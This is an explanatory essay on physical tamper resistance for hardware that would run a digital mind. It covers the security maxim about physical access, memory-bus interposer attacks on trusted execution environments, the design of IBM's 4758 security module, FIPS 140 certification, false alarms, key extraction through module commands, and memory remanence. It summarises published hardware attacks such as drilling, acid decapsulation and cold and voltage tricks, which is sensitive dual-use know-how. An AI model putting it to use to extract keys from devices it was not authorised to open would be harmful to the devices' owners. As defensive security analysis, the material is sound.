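# Physical tamper resistance for the hardware that runs a digital mind

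## The physical-access maxim and what the holder of a mind's hardware can do

Tamper-resistant hardware is designed to stop the person holding it from extracting the secrets stored inside. For example, the chip in a bank card contains a key that the customer cannot easily read out, even though they carry the card. Banks, telephone companies, satellite broadcasters and armies have relied on such devices for decades, and people have been breaking them for about as long.

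A digital mind runs as software and may be either an emulated human brain or an artificial mind. Emulating a human brain, which remains hypothetical, would mean scanning it in fine detail and running a model accurate enough to work the same way. Either kind of mind depends entirely on the computers that store and run it, and a person or organisation, here called the holder, may seize those computers and keep them. A well-known maxim of computer security implies that the devices that guard a bank's cryptographic keys could not protect a mind from its holder.

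### The third "immutable law"

The maxim's standard wording is Law #3 of Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, an essay Scott Culp wrote in 2000: "If a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to your computer ..." Culp called the laws immutable because he thought the problems they describe "result from the way computers work", so no software vendor could patch them away.

The essay lists crude attacks, such as taking a sledgehammer to the machine or holding it for ransom, and others more useful to an intruder who wants the data. The intruder can move the hard drive to another computer and read it there, or bypass a start-up password by replacing the chips that hold the start-up program. The intruder can also copy the drive, take the copy home and guess passwords with "all the time in the world".

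These attacks work because an ordinary computer's login screen and file permissions are software, and they protect the data only while that software is running. If the drive is moved to another machine, that machine can read its bytes without enforcing the permissions. Petter Nordahl-Hagen's boot disk started a Windows machine under Linux, opened the Windows drive and wrote a new administrator password to it. Johansson recalled in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* (2008) that the tool needed physical access and a minute or two.

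Encrypting the drive reduces the problem of protecting an enormous file to that of protecting a short key. The key is a secret number used to scramble the data, and its length doesn't depend on how much data there is. A key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes, is enough for a letter or a whole mind. Without it the holder can only guess, and with 2^256 possible keys (about 10^77), guessing is hopeless. But Culp's seventh law is that encrypted data is only as secure as its key, and the essay adds that anyone determined enough can find a key stored on the computer, since the computer's own software has to find it too.

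Johansson asked whether Law #3 still held after the arrival of full-drive encryption, and answered with "a firm probably". Computers usually keep the encryption key in a Trusted Platform Module, a small internal security chip, so that they can start unattended. A thief can therefore switch the machine on, let it unlock its own drive, and read the memory through a port that gives plugged-in devices direct access to it. Keeping the key on a separate token is better, but the thief can target the token or its owner. Johansson thought that, of the first three laws, the third stood "on the shakiest ground" but still applied.

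Processor makers have since tried to protect the memory as well. A trusted execution environment encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, this should keep the data private even when an attacker controls all the software on the machine. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix broke this protection by fitting an interposer, a circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot, and recording the encrypted traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, traces the weakness to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted output for as long as the key stays the same. An attacker can therefore compile a dictionary that matches encrypted values to easily guessed contents, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement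 describes, and eventually recover secret keys. CyberInsider reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that some of it was second-hand.

The stolen keys included those for attestation, the signed statement a machine uses to prove to a remote party that it is genuine and protected. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said attackers can use these keys to defeat the equivalent protection on Nvidia's graphics processors and run AI workloads without any protection. For a digital mind, this is worse than a leak because friends checking remotely that the mind was running on a safe machine could receive a valid signature from an unsafe one.

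### What the hardware contains

To whoever holds its hardware, a digital mind consists of a few kinds of data. The long-term structure, which makes it this particular mind, is the connections and their strengths in an emulated brain, or the trained weights in an artificial network. It is large, changes slowly, and is stored on drives as well as in memory. The working state is what the mind is currently perceiving and thinking. It is held in fast memory, changes constantly, and is lost soon after the power goes off unless the machine has saved it.

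Keys take up almost no space and unlock everything else. Some may also let the mind sign its messages, so that others know who sent them. Inputs, such as sights, sounds, messages and the time of day, are harder to protect because they arrive from outside over wires that the holder owns, and encrypting the drive doesn't affect what those wires carry.

A thief who pulls an unencrypted drive from a switched-off machine gets the mind's structure and whatever state the machine last saved. Tapping the unprotected memory of a running machine gives the thief both the structure and the mind's current state.

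### Reading, altering and running

What the holder of a mind's hardware might want is less obvious than what a thief of bank keys wants, which is only the keys. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states, or copy it without its knowledge. The paper also quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza on the "godlike powers" of someone who runs a simulated world, who could adjust a mind's psychological parameters, stage disasters around it, or return it to a save point. These abuses fall under three aims, and a defence against one may not protect against the others.

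Reading the mind means obtaining its structure or state in usable form. Whoever can read it can copy it and run the copies on their own machines, without the original hardware's protections. The defence is to encrypt the mind with a key that the holder of the hardware cannot get.

Altering the mind means changing its structure or state, for example by deleting a memory, weakening a scruple, or adding a loyalty. Encryption makes this harder but does not prevent it, because a holder who cannot read a block of memory can still overwrite it or replace it with an older version. An attacker who cannot read the memory would mostly cause damage, but that may be all the attacker wants. To stop alteration, the machine has to check its data, typically by storing beside each block a short code that only someone with the secret key could have computed, and stop running if the code is wrong.

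The holder can run the mind under conditions of their choosing without reading or altering it. Suppose the machine is perfectly sealed and, like Johansson's laptop, unlocks itself at power-on. The holder can plug it in, feed it any inputs, and pause it or leave it without input for a year, all without breaking the encryption. To defend against this, the device needs some control over when it runs and which inputs it accepts, and a way to detect that it has been rewound to a saved state and is repeating the same hour.

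Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in *Secure homes for digital people*, a 2021 essay that starts from the fear that someone could take a digital person's code and run "tons of copies in horrible conditions". Christiano wanted to guarantee that digital people control their own surroundings and sensations, and that nobody duplicates or rewinds them without permission. The proposed method is mostly mathematical. Christiano would use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs while its workings stay hidden, on the person together with a virtual home that the person controls. The holder would then have all the code but could learn nothing useful from it.

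Obfuscation would make sealed boxes much less important if it didn't slow programs down so much. Christiano put the slowdown closer to a factor of ten billion than to a factor of ten, and guessed that better methods might some day reduce it to two, or might leave it at ten thousand. Obfuscation also doesn't stop a holder with ordinary computers from running the same scrambled program many times. The simplest remedy in the essay is a small piece of tamper-resistant hardware, so even a mind protected mainly by obfuscation may still need some physical protection.

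Chomanski proposes an institutional remedy in which competing bodies have power over one another, so that no single one has a mind at its mercy. The reasoning, which also applies to hardware, is that vulnerability is a matter of degree and falls as the more powerful party's discretion becomes less arbitrary. Laws reduce the discretion of holders who obey them or fear the courts, and a device that does not release its key would extend that limit to holders who do neither.

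### Resistance, evidence, detection, response

Engineers divide physical defences by what happens when somebody tries to get in, and Weingart (1999), in *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses*, a set of slides from IBM's research laboratory, gives examples of each kind. Tamper resistance makes intrusion hard, through weight, tough materials or coatings on the chip. Tamper evidence makes intrusion leave a trace: a holographic seal that tears, paint that bleeds. Tamper detection makes the device itself notice, by means of a membrane around it or sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage. Tamper response makes the device act on what it has noticed, and the usual act is zeroization, the rapid and deliberate erasure of its keys. (People in the field also say "tamper resistance" loosely for the whole subject.)

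All four are older than computers. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes paper keys carried in "tattle-tale containers" that showed whether anyone had opened them, and mechanical cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case.

Against a holder, the four protections are far from equally useful. Evidence is worthless if the only person who will ever inspect the seal is the one who broke it. Resistance delays an attacker, which is useful when somebody is coming to help. An early objection to the maxim, in the trade magazine Datamation, was that security is still useful once an attacker has physical access, because physical security is meant to slow a burglar by five or ten minutes until the police arrive. According to the same article, though, a thief who gets the machine out of the building can work on it without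 interruption. For a seized mind, no police are coming, or they have already failed to come. That leaves detection and response, in which the device itself must notice the attack and act on it. The short key makes this feasible, because a machine under attack could hardly erase an entire mind from its drives in time but might manage to erase 32 bytes.

### Who is attacking

How strong the protection has to be depends on the attacker. Anderson's chapter reproduces the three classes of attacker that IBM defined when it launched its 4753 security module in 1991. Class 1 attackers are "clever outsiders", who are often very intelligent but have limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit existing weaknesses rather than create new ones. Class 2 attackers are "knowledgeable insiders", who have specialised training, potential access to most of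 the system and, often, advanced instruments. Class 3 attackers are "funded organisations", which can assemble teams of specialists, design new attacks and use the best analysis tools in existence, and may recruit insiders. A typical microcontroller should stop a clever outsider, the early 4753 was meant to stop an insider, and its successor, the 4758, was meant to stop a funded organisation.

Anderson calls IBM's classification "now a bit dated". Clever outsiders now rent the kind of equipment that funded organisations use. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rewire the inside of a chip, rents for about a hundred dollars an hour. The funded organisations now include commercial competitors and university groups as well as national laboratories. IBM ranked attackers on a single scale from amateur to state, but skill, tools and money now have to be assessed separately. The tools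 have become cheap, while experienced reverse engineers are, according to Anderson, still in short supply. Capable AI systems could plausibly make their skills easier to obtain too.

The classes also don't account for how long an attacker has access to the hardware. A bank keeps its security modules in a guarded room and has somebody accompany the maintenance engineer, so even a well-equipped insider gets only short visits. The holder of a mind's hardware has no such limit. A class 1 attacker with twenty years may be more dangerous than a class 3 attacker with a weekend, particularly if the available tools improve over that time.

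Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, found that whether brain emulation would be catastrophic depends largely on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners of computing power can in practice prevent its theft, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) partly explains this risk. An emulation can make as many copies of itself as its resources allow, so a thousand times the hardware could mean a thousand times the capacity. Emulations that have reason to fear their rivals may also have reason to attack first.

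Eckersley and Sandberg drew a policy conclusion from the same premise. If the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, developing the technology in the open makes it safer; if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be more dangerous. They leaned tentatively towards the first possibility, and so towards open research. Their concern was mainly the theft of computing power. Stealing a mind is somewhat different, but preventing it also depends on secure hardware. Physical seizure is harder to defend against in one respect, because the owner of a networked computer can repair a flaw after the first break-in, while a seized machine has only the defences it had on the day it was taken.

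### Law or summary

Microsoft has kept the maxim. Its *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)* softened the first law, on running a stranger's program, by adding the word "solely", but left the third law, which is the maxim, unchanged. Its current guidance for security architects still includes the maxim among "technical truths that always hold".

A security maxim is unlikely to hold in every case. Johnston's *Physical Security Maxims* (2008), a half-joking list from Argonne National Laboratory, rates its own entries as right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In one entry, Johnston ranks the belief that every security device can be defeated as the third most common excuse for not fixing vulnerabilities. People regularly use this excuse. Johansson reports that they cited Law #3 to dismiss vulnerability reports, including Nordahl-Hagen's boot disk. After the 2025 memory attacks, AMD announced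 in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks were "out of scope", and Intel took the same position. Yet *TEE Anchor* notes that an earlier Intel design for consumer machines had resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write. In that case, the holder of the hardware succeeds because of an engineering decision that the maxim helped to encourage.

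Devices designed to resist physical attack have a mixed record. *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, an earlier paper by Anderson and Kuhn, found that attackers routinely broke smartcards, and that even a chip which a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available" was vulnerable. But Anderson writes in his later chapter that the best modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack. He and his students worked on the IBM 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never broke its hardware, though they did extract keys through flaws in its software commands. Five years of failure by a strong university team is good evidence that a holder does not always win, but much weaker evidence about a holder with better tools and no deadline. These results leave open whether the maxim is true of any device that anyone could build or only reflects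 how badly most devices are built.

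## Sealed modules that erase their keys when opened

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small sealed computer that keeps cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the bank's main computer passes the encrypted PIN to the module, which decrypts it, checks it and returns only yes or no. According to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, the idea goes back to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla proposed a black box for managing PINs. Banks adopted it because they doubted that ordinary operating systems could keep PINs from bank staff.

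A digital mind could use the same arrangement, with the module storing the master key that unlocks the mind's encrypted drives. The module could not also run the mind, because the hardware for that would need a far larger enclosure.

The best-documented module is the IBM 4758, a card for a server's expansion slot that went on sale in August 1997. It had a 66 MHz 486-class processor and four megabytes of working memory, about as much as a home computer of a few years earlier. Smith and Weingart (1998), two members of the team that built it, explained its defences in detail in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*.

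### From the case to the key

The 4758 probably has metal shielding in two places. Smith and Weingart describe a grounded shield around the finished package, while Anderson puts aluminium shielding underneath the sensing layer. A labelled diagram of such a card in Weingart's 1999 slides shows a metal shield on the outside and another cover directly over the circuit board.

The outer shield keeps interference out and weakens the radio signals an eavesdropper might pick up. The potting beneath it is a resin that the manufacturer pours around the package and that sets hard. The resin surrounds the tamper mesh, a dense pattern of conductors. A change in their electrical properties signals an intrusion. IBM made the mesh from flexible sheets and wrapped them around the inner package like gift wrap. A thin flat cable came out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole.

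IBM made the mesh's conductors by doping four overlapping zigzag paths into a urethane sheet instead of using metal. It then potted the sheet in a chemically similar resin, so an attacker cutting into the resin has trouble finding a conductor or attaching a wire to one. Anything that removes the resin also tends to damage the conductors.

The aluminium cover and a filter on the power supply are under the mesh. They protect against side channels, which are unintended outputs, such as radiation or power use, that depend on the secrets being processed. The filter blocks fluctuations at the frequencies the processor uses for computing. Anderson explains that the cover is inside the mesh because an opponent who could reach it might cut a slot that worked as an antenna.

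The module keeps its keys in 8.5 kilobytes of static memory, which has room for more than 250 keys of 32 bytes. Static memory keeps its contents only while it has power, which a battery supplies when the server is off. The module can therefore destroy its keys just by cutting the power to this memory. It can protect much more than 8.5 kilobytes of data, since anything encrypted under those keys can be stored in permanent memory or on the server's own disks.

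Cutting the power reliably erases static memory only under normal conditions, however. Deep cold or ionising radiation can make the memory hold its contents without power, so the module has sensors for both. The circuit erases the keys if it detects significant radiation, or if the temperature falls below a preset level, before the cold can preserve them. The processor stops if it gets hotter than its operating limit, but the circuit erases the keys only if the temperature passes the higher limit for storage. Low voltage also only stops the processor, because the voltage drops every time somebody switches the server off, but the module treats excessive voltage as an attack. Another circuit regulates the clock signal, because an extra or missing pulse can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a wrong password.

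*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, Weingart's 2000 survey, notes that the usual radiation sensor measures intensity at each moment rather than the total dose. Weak radiation below the trip point could therefore imprint unchanging data over a long period. Weingart knew of no dose sensor that was small, cheap and low-power enough to use instead, so designers had to choose a trip point by guessing how long an attacker would wait. Designers also have to consider combinations of conditions. A chip's maker may guarantee that it works at high temperature and that it works at low voltage, but not say what happens when both occur at once. A thorough designer has to find out and set the alarms accordingly.

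### One attempt with a drill

Switching off the server does not help a holder who then removes a 4758 to drill into it, because the module's battery still powers the key memory and the alarm circuit.

The holder drills through the outer shield and into the resin, which easily snaps drill bits. In *Hardware Security Modules*, Smith (2010) recalls the laboratory that evaluated the 4758 joking that its test unit ended up looking "like a porcupine". With a better bit and more patience, the holder can drill deeper but can't see where the mesh begins.

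If the drill bit cuts a conductor in the mesh, the circuit opens and the resistance rises sharply. If it only nicks a conductor, the resistance rises less. A metal bit that touches two conductors at once shorts them together and lowers the resistance. The alarm circuit responds to all of these changes, and also to accidental contact between layers of the mesh.

The alarm circuit then connects the power pin of the key memory straight to ground, which drains the memory instead of just disconnecting it. Engineers call this a crowbar. At the same time, the circuit isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current could otherwise leak in through them and preserve the keys. It also holds the processor in reset. None of this requires a program to run, so it can still work if the drill has gone through the processor.

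The holder now has a module with a hole in it, some encrypted data in permanent memory, and no key.

An attacker could try to disable such a module before it can erase its keys. Weingart's survey describes doing this with shaped charges, small explosives that drive a jet of material through a target at up to 25,000 feet per second. At that speed the jet crosses a centimetre in a little over a millionth of a second and might destroy the erasing circuit before it has drained the memory. The attacker would then have between a few seconds and a minute to break in and restore power to the memory chips. Weingart reports no case of anyone doing this to a module, but kits for precision cutting with explosives were already available to universities.

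### Twenty years of attacks and answers

IBM and its competitors arrived at this design after a series of simpler attacks defeated their earlier modules. The IBM 3848, the earliest civilian module known to Anderson, Bond and colleagues (*Cryptographic processors*, 2005), stood in a steel cabinet beside a mainframe. Switches on the cabinet erased the keys when anyone opened it. Other early modules ran the memory's power through switches on the lid, so opening the lid also erased the keys.

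An attacker who knew where the switches were could drill through the steel somewhere else. Manufacturers added tilt switches, seismometers and photocells to detect light, but the batteries still needed changing every year or two. The technician who changed them could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. According to the earlier paper *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note*, banks accepted this risk because they supervised the visits.

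By about 2000 the better products had moved the batteries outside and set everything else in solid epoxy. This left nothing inside for a technician to service, and a guard was supposed to notice if the technician began drilling. Anderson doubts the guard would notice, since someone on the minimum wage would not know what a normal repair looked like. Someone left alone with the module for even a short time could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and touch a probe to one of the chips. Scraping was supposed to wreck the components, but a patient attacker could avoid this, and a recording from a single wire inside the processor could be enough to work out the key.

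IBM's µABYSS system of the mid-1980s improved on this by putting a sensor inside the epoxy, a winding of nichrome wire less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Weingart (1989) explains in *Tamper-resistant packaging for protection of information stored in electronic circuitry*, a patent that IBM filed in 1986, that nichrome was chosen because it is hard to attach anything to and because its high resistance means that a small break or short produces a measurable change. Particles of alumina or silica in the epoxy make it difficult to machine.

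The patent also compares the module with a bank vault. A thief can buy several identical electronic devices and sacrifice a few to find out where the sensors are, whereas failing to open one vault teaches him little about the next. IBM therefore wound the wire loosely so that its position varied between units. This precaution is important when someone holds a mind's hardware, because they get only one attempt at the module that matters but can practise on any others they can buy.

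Random winding makes a map of one unit's wires useless for another, but it doesn't help once the wires are visible. Anderson notes that an attacker can slowly sandblast the epoxy until the wires are exposed, then connect a bypass around each section before cutting it. IBM's next module, the 4753, replaced the wire with a membrane printed in conductive ink and surrounded it with a tougher, chemically similar material. According to Weingart's survey, a flexible membrane is better than the cheaper alternative, an ordinary circuit board used as a lid, because the board's copper lines are evenly spaced and easy to solder to, while a folded sheet has no regular surface for a machine tool to follow. The 4758 then added the four overlapping patterns and made the conductors even harder to distinguish from the resin.

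*Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?* (Skorobogatov, 2018) describes an experiment relevant to the older epoxy designs, in which a chip was exposed while still running. The target was a Vasco Digipass 270, a small battery-powered token that generates login codes. It keeps its signing key in static memory and loses it if the power fails or the chip resets. Skorobogatov wrapped the working circuit board in insulating and aluminium tape, cut an opening over the chip, and applied drops of concentrated nitric acid at 60 °C, washing each away with acetone after a few seconds. Within minutes the acid had removed the epoxy from the chip's surface, and the token still worked.

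The experiment shows less than Anderson claims when he cites it as proof that a good laboratory can attack live circuits protected by wires in epoxy. The token had no tamper mesh, the wires in its epoxy were the ordinary bonding wires that connect a chip to its board, and Skorobogatov exposed the chip but did not read out the key. The experiment does remove one reason for trusting epoxy around a powered circuit. Weingart's survey had listed conductivity as the main drawback of cutting with acid, since a conducting liquid can cause short circuits, but Skorobogatov found that sufficiently concentrated acid caused none. Attacking a sensor winding this way would be harder, because the acid would have to dissolve the resin without dissolving the wire's insulation. Weingart therefore recommends making the resin and the insulation as chemically alike as possible.

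### Four levels of certification

A buyer can't judge a sealed module from the outside, and opening the module destroys it. Buyers therefore rely on FIPS 140, a US government standard under which licensed laboratories test cryptographic modules and rate them from level 1 to level 4.

For physical security, level 1 requires little more than ordinary commercial construction. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating that shows damage. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure, and if the module has doors or removable covers, opening them must erase the keys. Level 4 requires a sensing envelope around the whole module, so that breaking in through a wall triggers the same response as lifting the lid. It also requires environmental failure protection, so the module must shut down or erase its keys when temperature or voltage leaves the safe range. The lid switch roughly corresponds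 to level 3, and the 4758 to level 4.

Anderson calls the difference between levels 3 and 4 a "huge gap" and says experts could often break level 3 devices easily. The gap arose when the government adapted a six-level scheme proposed by IBM engineers, keeping the first three levels, dropping the next two and making the sixth into level 4. Many of the better commercial products from the 1990s to 2019 aimed for security between levels 3 and 4, which the trade called level 3.5 or 3+. Tech Monitor reported that the original 4758 was the first product of any kind to reach level 4, but Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* records a version of the 4758 with an overall rating of 3. Its design and interfaces were rated at level 4, but its physical security was level 3 with environmental protection added.

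A newer version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019. It mostly refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and a companion document on testing. Critics had complained that the old scheme neglected software flaws and some side channels and was aimed at outdated technology. The two versions ran side by side for several years, but certificates under FIPS 140-2 moved to historical status on 21 September 2026. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* links that date to new federal purchasing rules.

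The change affects the best-known level 4 modules. IBM's 4770 had an overall level 4 rating under FIPS 140-2, and IBM (2023) stated that it met level 4 in every applicable area, but NIST's *Certificate #4558* gave the rating a sunset date of 21 September 2026. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists the same level and date for the previous model. NIST had already moved the older 4767 to its historical list "due to sunsetting". These changes don't imply that anyone found a weakness in the hardware. But these level 4 ratings belong to a retired standard, and the FIPS 140-3 certificates that Utimaco, Yubico and Thales TCT have announced are for level 3. Somebody choosing a module to protect a mind from its holder should check the physical security rating in particular, and shouldn't assume that a newer certificate means a stronger module.

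### Alarms that go off by mistake

A security module's tamper alarm can miss an attack or go off without one. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and a false alarm destroys the module's keys.

Temperature causes the most trouble. The module has to erase its keys when it gets too cold, because an attacker could otherwise freeze the memory so that it keeps the keys after they cut the power. But the hold of a cargo aircraft can get as cold as −40 °C, so shipping can also trigger the erasure. Modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay no longer worked when they arrived. Smith and Weingart knowingly accepted this problem when they designed the 4758. They wanted each card to generate its secret keys at the factory, before anyone could tamper with it in transit, so the card had to stay within its safe temperature range for the whole journey. Loading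 the keys after delivery would have made shipping easier but the card less secure.

A module has to erase its keys before an apparent attack is confirmed, because a real one may have succeeded by then. Smith and Weingart list badly handled battery changes and cold storage among the innocent causes of erasure. The manufacturer may then want to revive a module whose hardware is sound, but it has to be sure that nobody opened and altered the module after the keys were erased. The module would have used the erased secrets to prove that it was genuine.

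Weingart's 1986 patent deals with a slower cause of false alarms, the drift in a wire's resistance as the wire ages and the temperature changes. If a designer expects 10 per cent drift over the product's life and compares the resistance with a fixed value, the alarm must ignore any change smaller than 10 per cent, and a careful attacker can work within that margin. The patented circuit instead stores a fresh measurement at every clock tick and compares the next one with it. The alarm then has to tolerate only the tiny drift between two ticks, so it can be far more sensitive. The circuit also adds up the signal over the whole interval, so an attacker can't escape detection by acting between measurements.

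A reference value that follows slow drift will follow it whatever the cause, so in principle an attacker could escape detection by changing the wire's resistance gradually enough to look like aging. Most ways of getting through a mesh are abrupt, so this may never have been a practical attack on µABYSS, but it might become one for an attacker who holds the device for years. Weingart's survey reports a similar weakness in piezoelectric plastic sheets, which produce a voltage when something presses on them. Vibration and changes in pressure can set them off, yet a slow enough puncture may not.

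Military equipment has to work from −55 °C to +155 °C, so armies have used a different method. Some of their devices keep the memory chips in steel cans with just enough thermite to destroy the chips without bursting the can. Burning the chips solves the problem of data that survives erasure, but a false alarm then destroys the chips as well as the data.

If a false alarm erases a bank's keys, staff can reload them from copies in a safe. But if a module holds the only copy of the key to a digital mind, a false alarm set off by a cold night in a warehouse would kill the mind, just as an attack would. The designer would then have to give the mind a backup elsewhere or make the alarms less sensitive, and less sensitive alarms would make it easier for whoever holds the module to tamper with it.

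### Getting the keys by asking for them

Anderson and his students got keys out of the 4758 with commands from IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the banking software that most customers ran on the card.

An anecdote in Anderson (2001), in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, shows how this kind of attack works. Anderson had designed a security module for banks, and one bank wanted to give its customers longer account numbers without changing their PINs. The module calculated PINs from account numbers, so the bank asked for a special command. A clerk would enter the old account number, the new one and the customer's PIN, and the module would return the difference between the old and new PINs. Anderson supplied the command and warned the bank to remove it after use, which the bank didn't do. About a year and a half later, one of its programmers realised that he could enter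 his own account number, the managing director's account number and his own PIN. The module would then tell him how to work out the director's PIN. (He reported it.)

Each command worked as its designer intended, but the secret leaked through a use nobody had thought of. The more commands a module has, the more combinations there are to check, and CCA had over a hundred commands. IBM had kept it compatible with the 3848 and with a rival's module, then extended it for other products. Its documentation called the command set comprehensive, which made Anderson uneasy, because people buy a security processor to rule out certain operations. Mike Bond and Anderson later found sequences of CCA commands that leaked PINs or keys. The 4758's operating system had been through formal verification, a mathematical check of its correctness, but this didn't prevent the leaks, because the flaws were in the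 application running on top.

The other breaks of expensive modules that Anderson describes were also logical. Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch reverse-engineered the software of the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3. They found code that let them add their own key without authentication, then use it to authorise the export of the module's live keys. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune attacked a SafeNet module made by Gemalto. Its software development kit included an emulator, a program that imitates the module on an ordinary computer. They fed the emulator malformed input until they found a buffer overflow, a bug that lets overlong data overwrite the memory beside it. The real module had the same bug, and they used it to install their own firmware without touching the mesh or the resin. The firmware survived restarts and could download all the secrets.

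Banks have responded partly by putting other barriers in front of the module, including firewalls sold for the purpose. But someone holding a seized module can unplug the firewall and send any commands they like, for as long as they like. A module for a digital mind would need a much shorter list of commands than CCA has, preferably short enough for someone to check every combination. Even a short list might be difficult to secure, because it would include at least one command the holder very much wants to use, the one that releases the key so the mind can start up each morning.

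### How much an unbroken record is worth

In late 2001, the University of Cambridge page *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* still reported "no known attack upon" the card's physical protection, though it explained how to extract a key by other means. Anderson's group later failed to defeat that protection. Their failure is stronger evidence of the card's security because the 4758 was a famous target with unusually full public documentation, and because manufacturers gave the group their competitors' products to test. An independent laboratory had also tried to get into the card. A casual thief, or even a fairly determined laboratory, would probably have failed as well.

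Anyone who wanted a bank's keys, however, could get them more easily by exploiting the module's commands or the bank's staff. Anderson tells of managers who gave both halves of a master key to the maintenance engineer to save themselves trouble, and of one dishonest engineer who had the managers type the halves into his laptop. Few people therefore had reason to spend years attacking the resin, and those who did may not have published their work. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the United States government had been working on physical security for more than 25 years and that its results remained classified.

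Smith and Weingart, who were designers themselves, wrote that "no provable tamper-proof system exists" and expected the contest between defender and attacker to continue. Smith later explained that a designer can list the attacks they have thought of and show that the module responds correctly to each one, and a laboratory can test that claim, but the module's security still depends on attackers using only the listed attacks. Estimates of an attack's cost have a similar weakness, because carrying out an expensive attack sets only an upper limit on the cost, and someone may find a cheaper method the next day.

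Skorobogatov's attack on a token is a small example of one that designers had not anticipated. It used hot acid, acetone and some aluminium tape to strip the package from a chip while the chip was running. Engineers had commonly believed this was impossible, and had relied on that belief to protect keys in battery-backed memory.

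## Erasing a key and what remains in memory

A sealed module that detects an intrusion has to destroy its keys before the intruder reaches them. The usual method is to cut the power to the memory, but this doesn't always erase the keys in time. Memory chips can keep their contents for seconds without power, or for hours if they are cold enough, and a chip that has stored the same key for years may contain most of that key again when it is next powered up. Engineers call this remanence.

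### Erasing 32 bytes instead of a mind

Cryptech, an open design for a hardware security module, has a separate memory of roughly 1,024 bits for its master key. When the tamper circuit goes off, it erases only this memory and leaves the other keys encrypted in place. The Dallas DS5002FP, a microcontroller for payment terminals and pay-TV in the 1990s, worked the same way. According to Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, it encrypted everything it wrote to outside memory, and an external alarm could erase the key through a special pin.

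Erasing only the key to an encrypted digital mind would be much faster than overwriting the mind itself. *Part II* of a report on hardware for verifying AI agreements (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives 100 gigabytes per second as the capacity of a modern data-centre network card. Nobody knows how much storage a mind would need, but if it were one petabyte (10^15 bytes), overwriting it at that rate would take 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. Overwriting a 256-bit key would take perhaps a hundred nanoseconds, limited by the memory chip's write time. A thousand such network cards working at once could overwrite the petabyte in ten seconds, but an intruder could cut the power before they finished.

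The holder still has the encrypted petabyte afterwards, and can keep it in case another copy of the key turns up or somebody breaks the cipher.

### From the alarm to an empty memory

Zeroization starts when a sensor detects the intrusion and signals the erasing circuit. The circuit stops the processor and then overwrites the key, cuts the memory's power, or does both. Finally, the charge in the memory cells has to drain away. Attackers have found ways to interfere with nearly all of these steps.

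Sometimes a device never receives the signal to erase its key, because the designer didn't expect that kind of theft. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested two hard disks that encrypted their own contents and asked for a password at power-on. They entered the password, then moved the data cable to a second computer while leaving the power connected. Neither disk erased its key, so they could read both there without entering the password again.

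The erasing circuit may also lack the power it needs. EEPROM, a type of memory that keeps data without power, needs a higher voltage for erasing than for reading. Early pay-TV cards received this voltage through a separate contact, which subscribers covered with tape so that the broadcaster could not delete channels they had stopped paying for. Later cards generated the voltage with a circuit on the chip. This made the trick harder, but an attacker with laboratory tools could still disable the circuit. This is a good reason to keep master keys in battery-backed static memory, where a loss of power helps to erase them.

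Even static memory can keep its data after the logic meant to erase it stops working. A transistor needs more voltage to switch than a memory cell needs to hold a bit. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2025) quickly dropped the supply voltage of programmable chips to a level between the two. The clock and the circuits that should have responded to the attack stopped, but the data stayed in place. Designers responded with erasing circuits that don't depend on a clock tick.

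In *Chypothermia*, Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) then defeated one of these newer circuits by also chilling the chip, which ran a version of OpenTitan, an open-source security processor. At room temperature, the chip's sensor detected the voltage drop and wiped the key. When they first chilled the chip to slightly above its temperature alarm's threshold of −40 °C, the sensor's logic slowed down, the clock stopped before the sensor could respond, and the key survived. The designer can't simply raise the threshold, because equipment for the Arctic has to work at −40 °C.

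To fix this, the same team surrounded the sensor with 1,500 tiny oscillators that switch on in the cold and keep it warm. This worked, but the chip's core then drew about 323 milliwatts instead of 30. A small battery holding three watt-hours would last about nine hours at that rate, so a seized module in a cold room would soon run out of power unless it turned the oscillators off, which would slow the sensor again.

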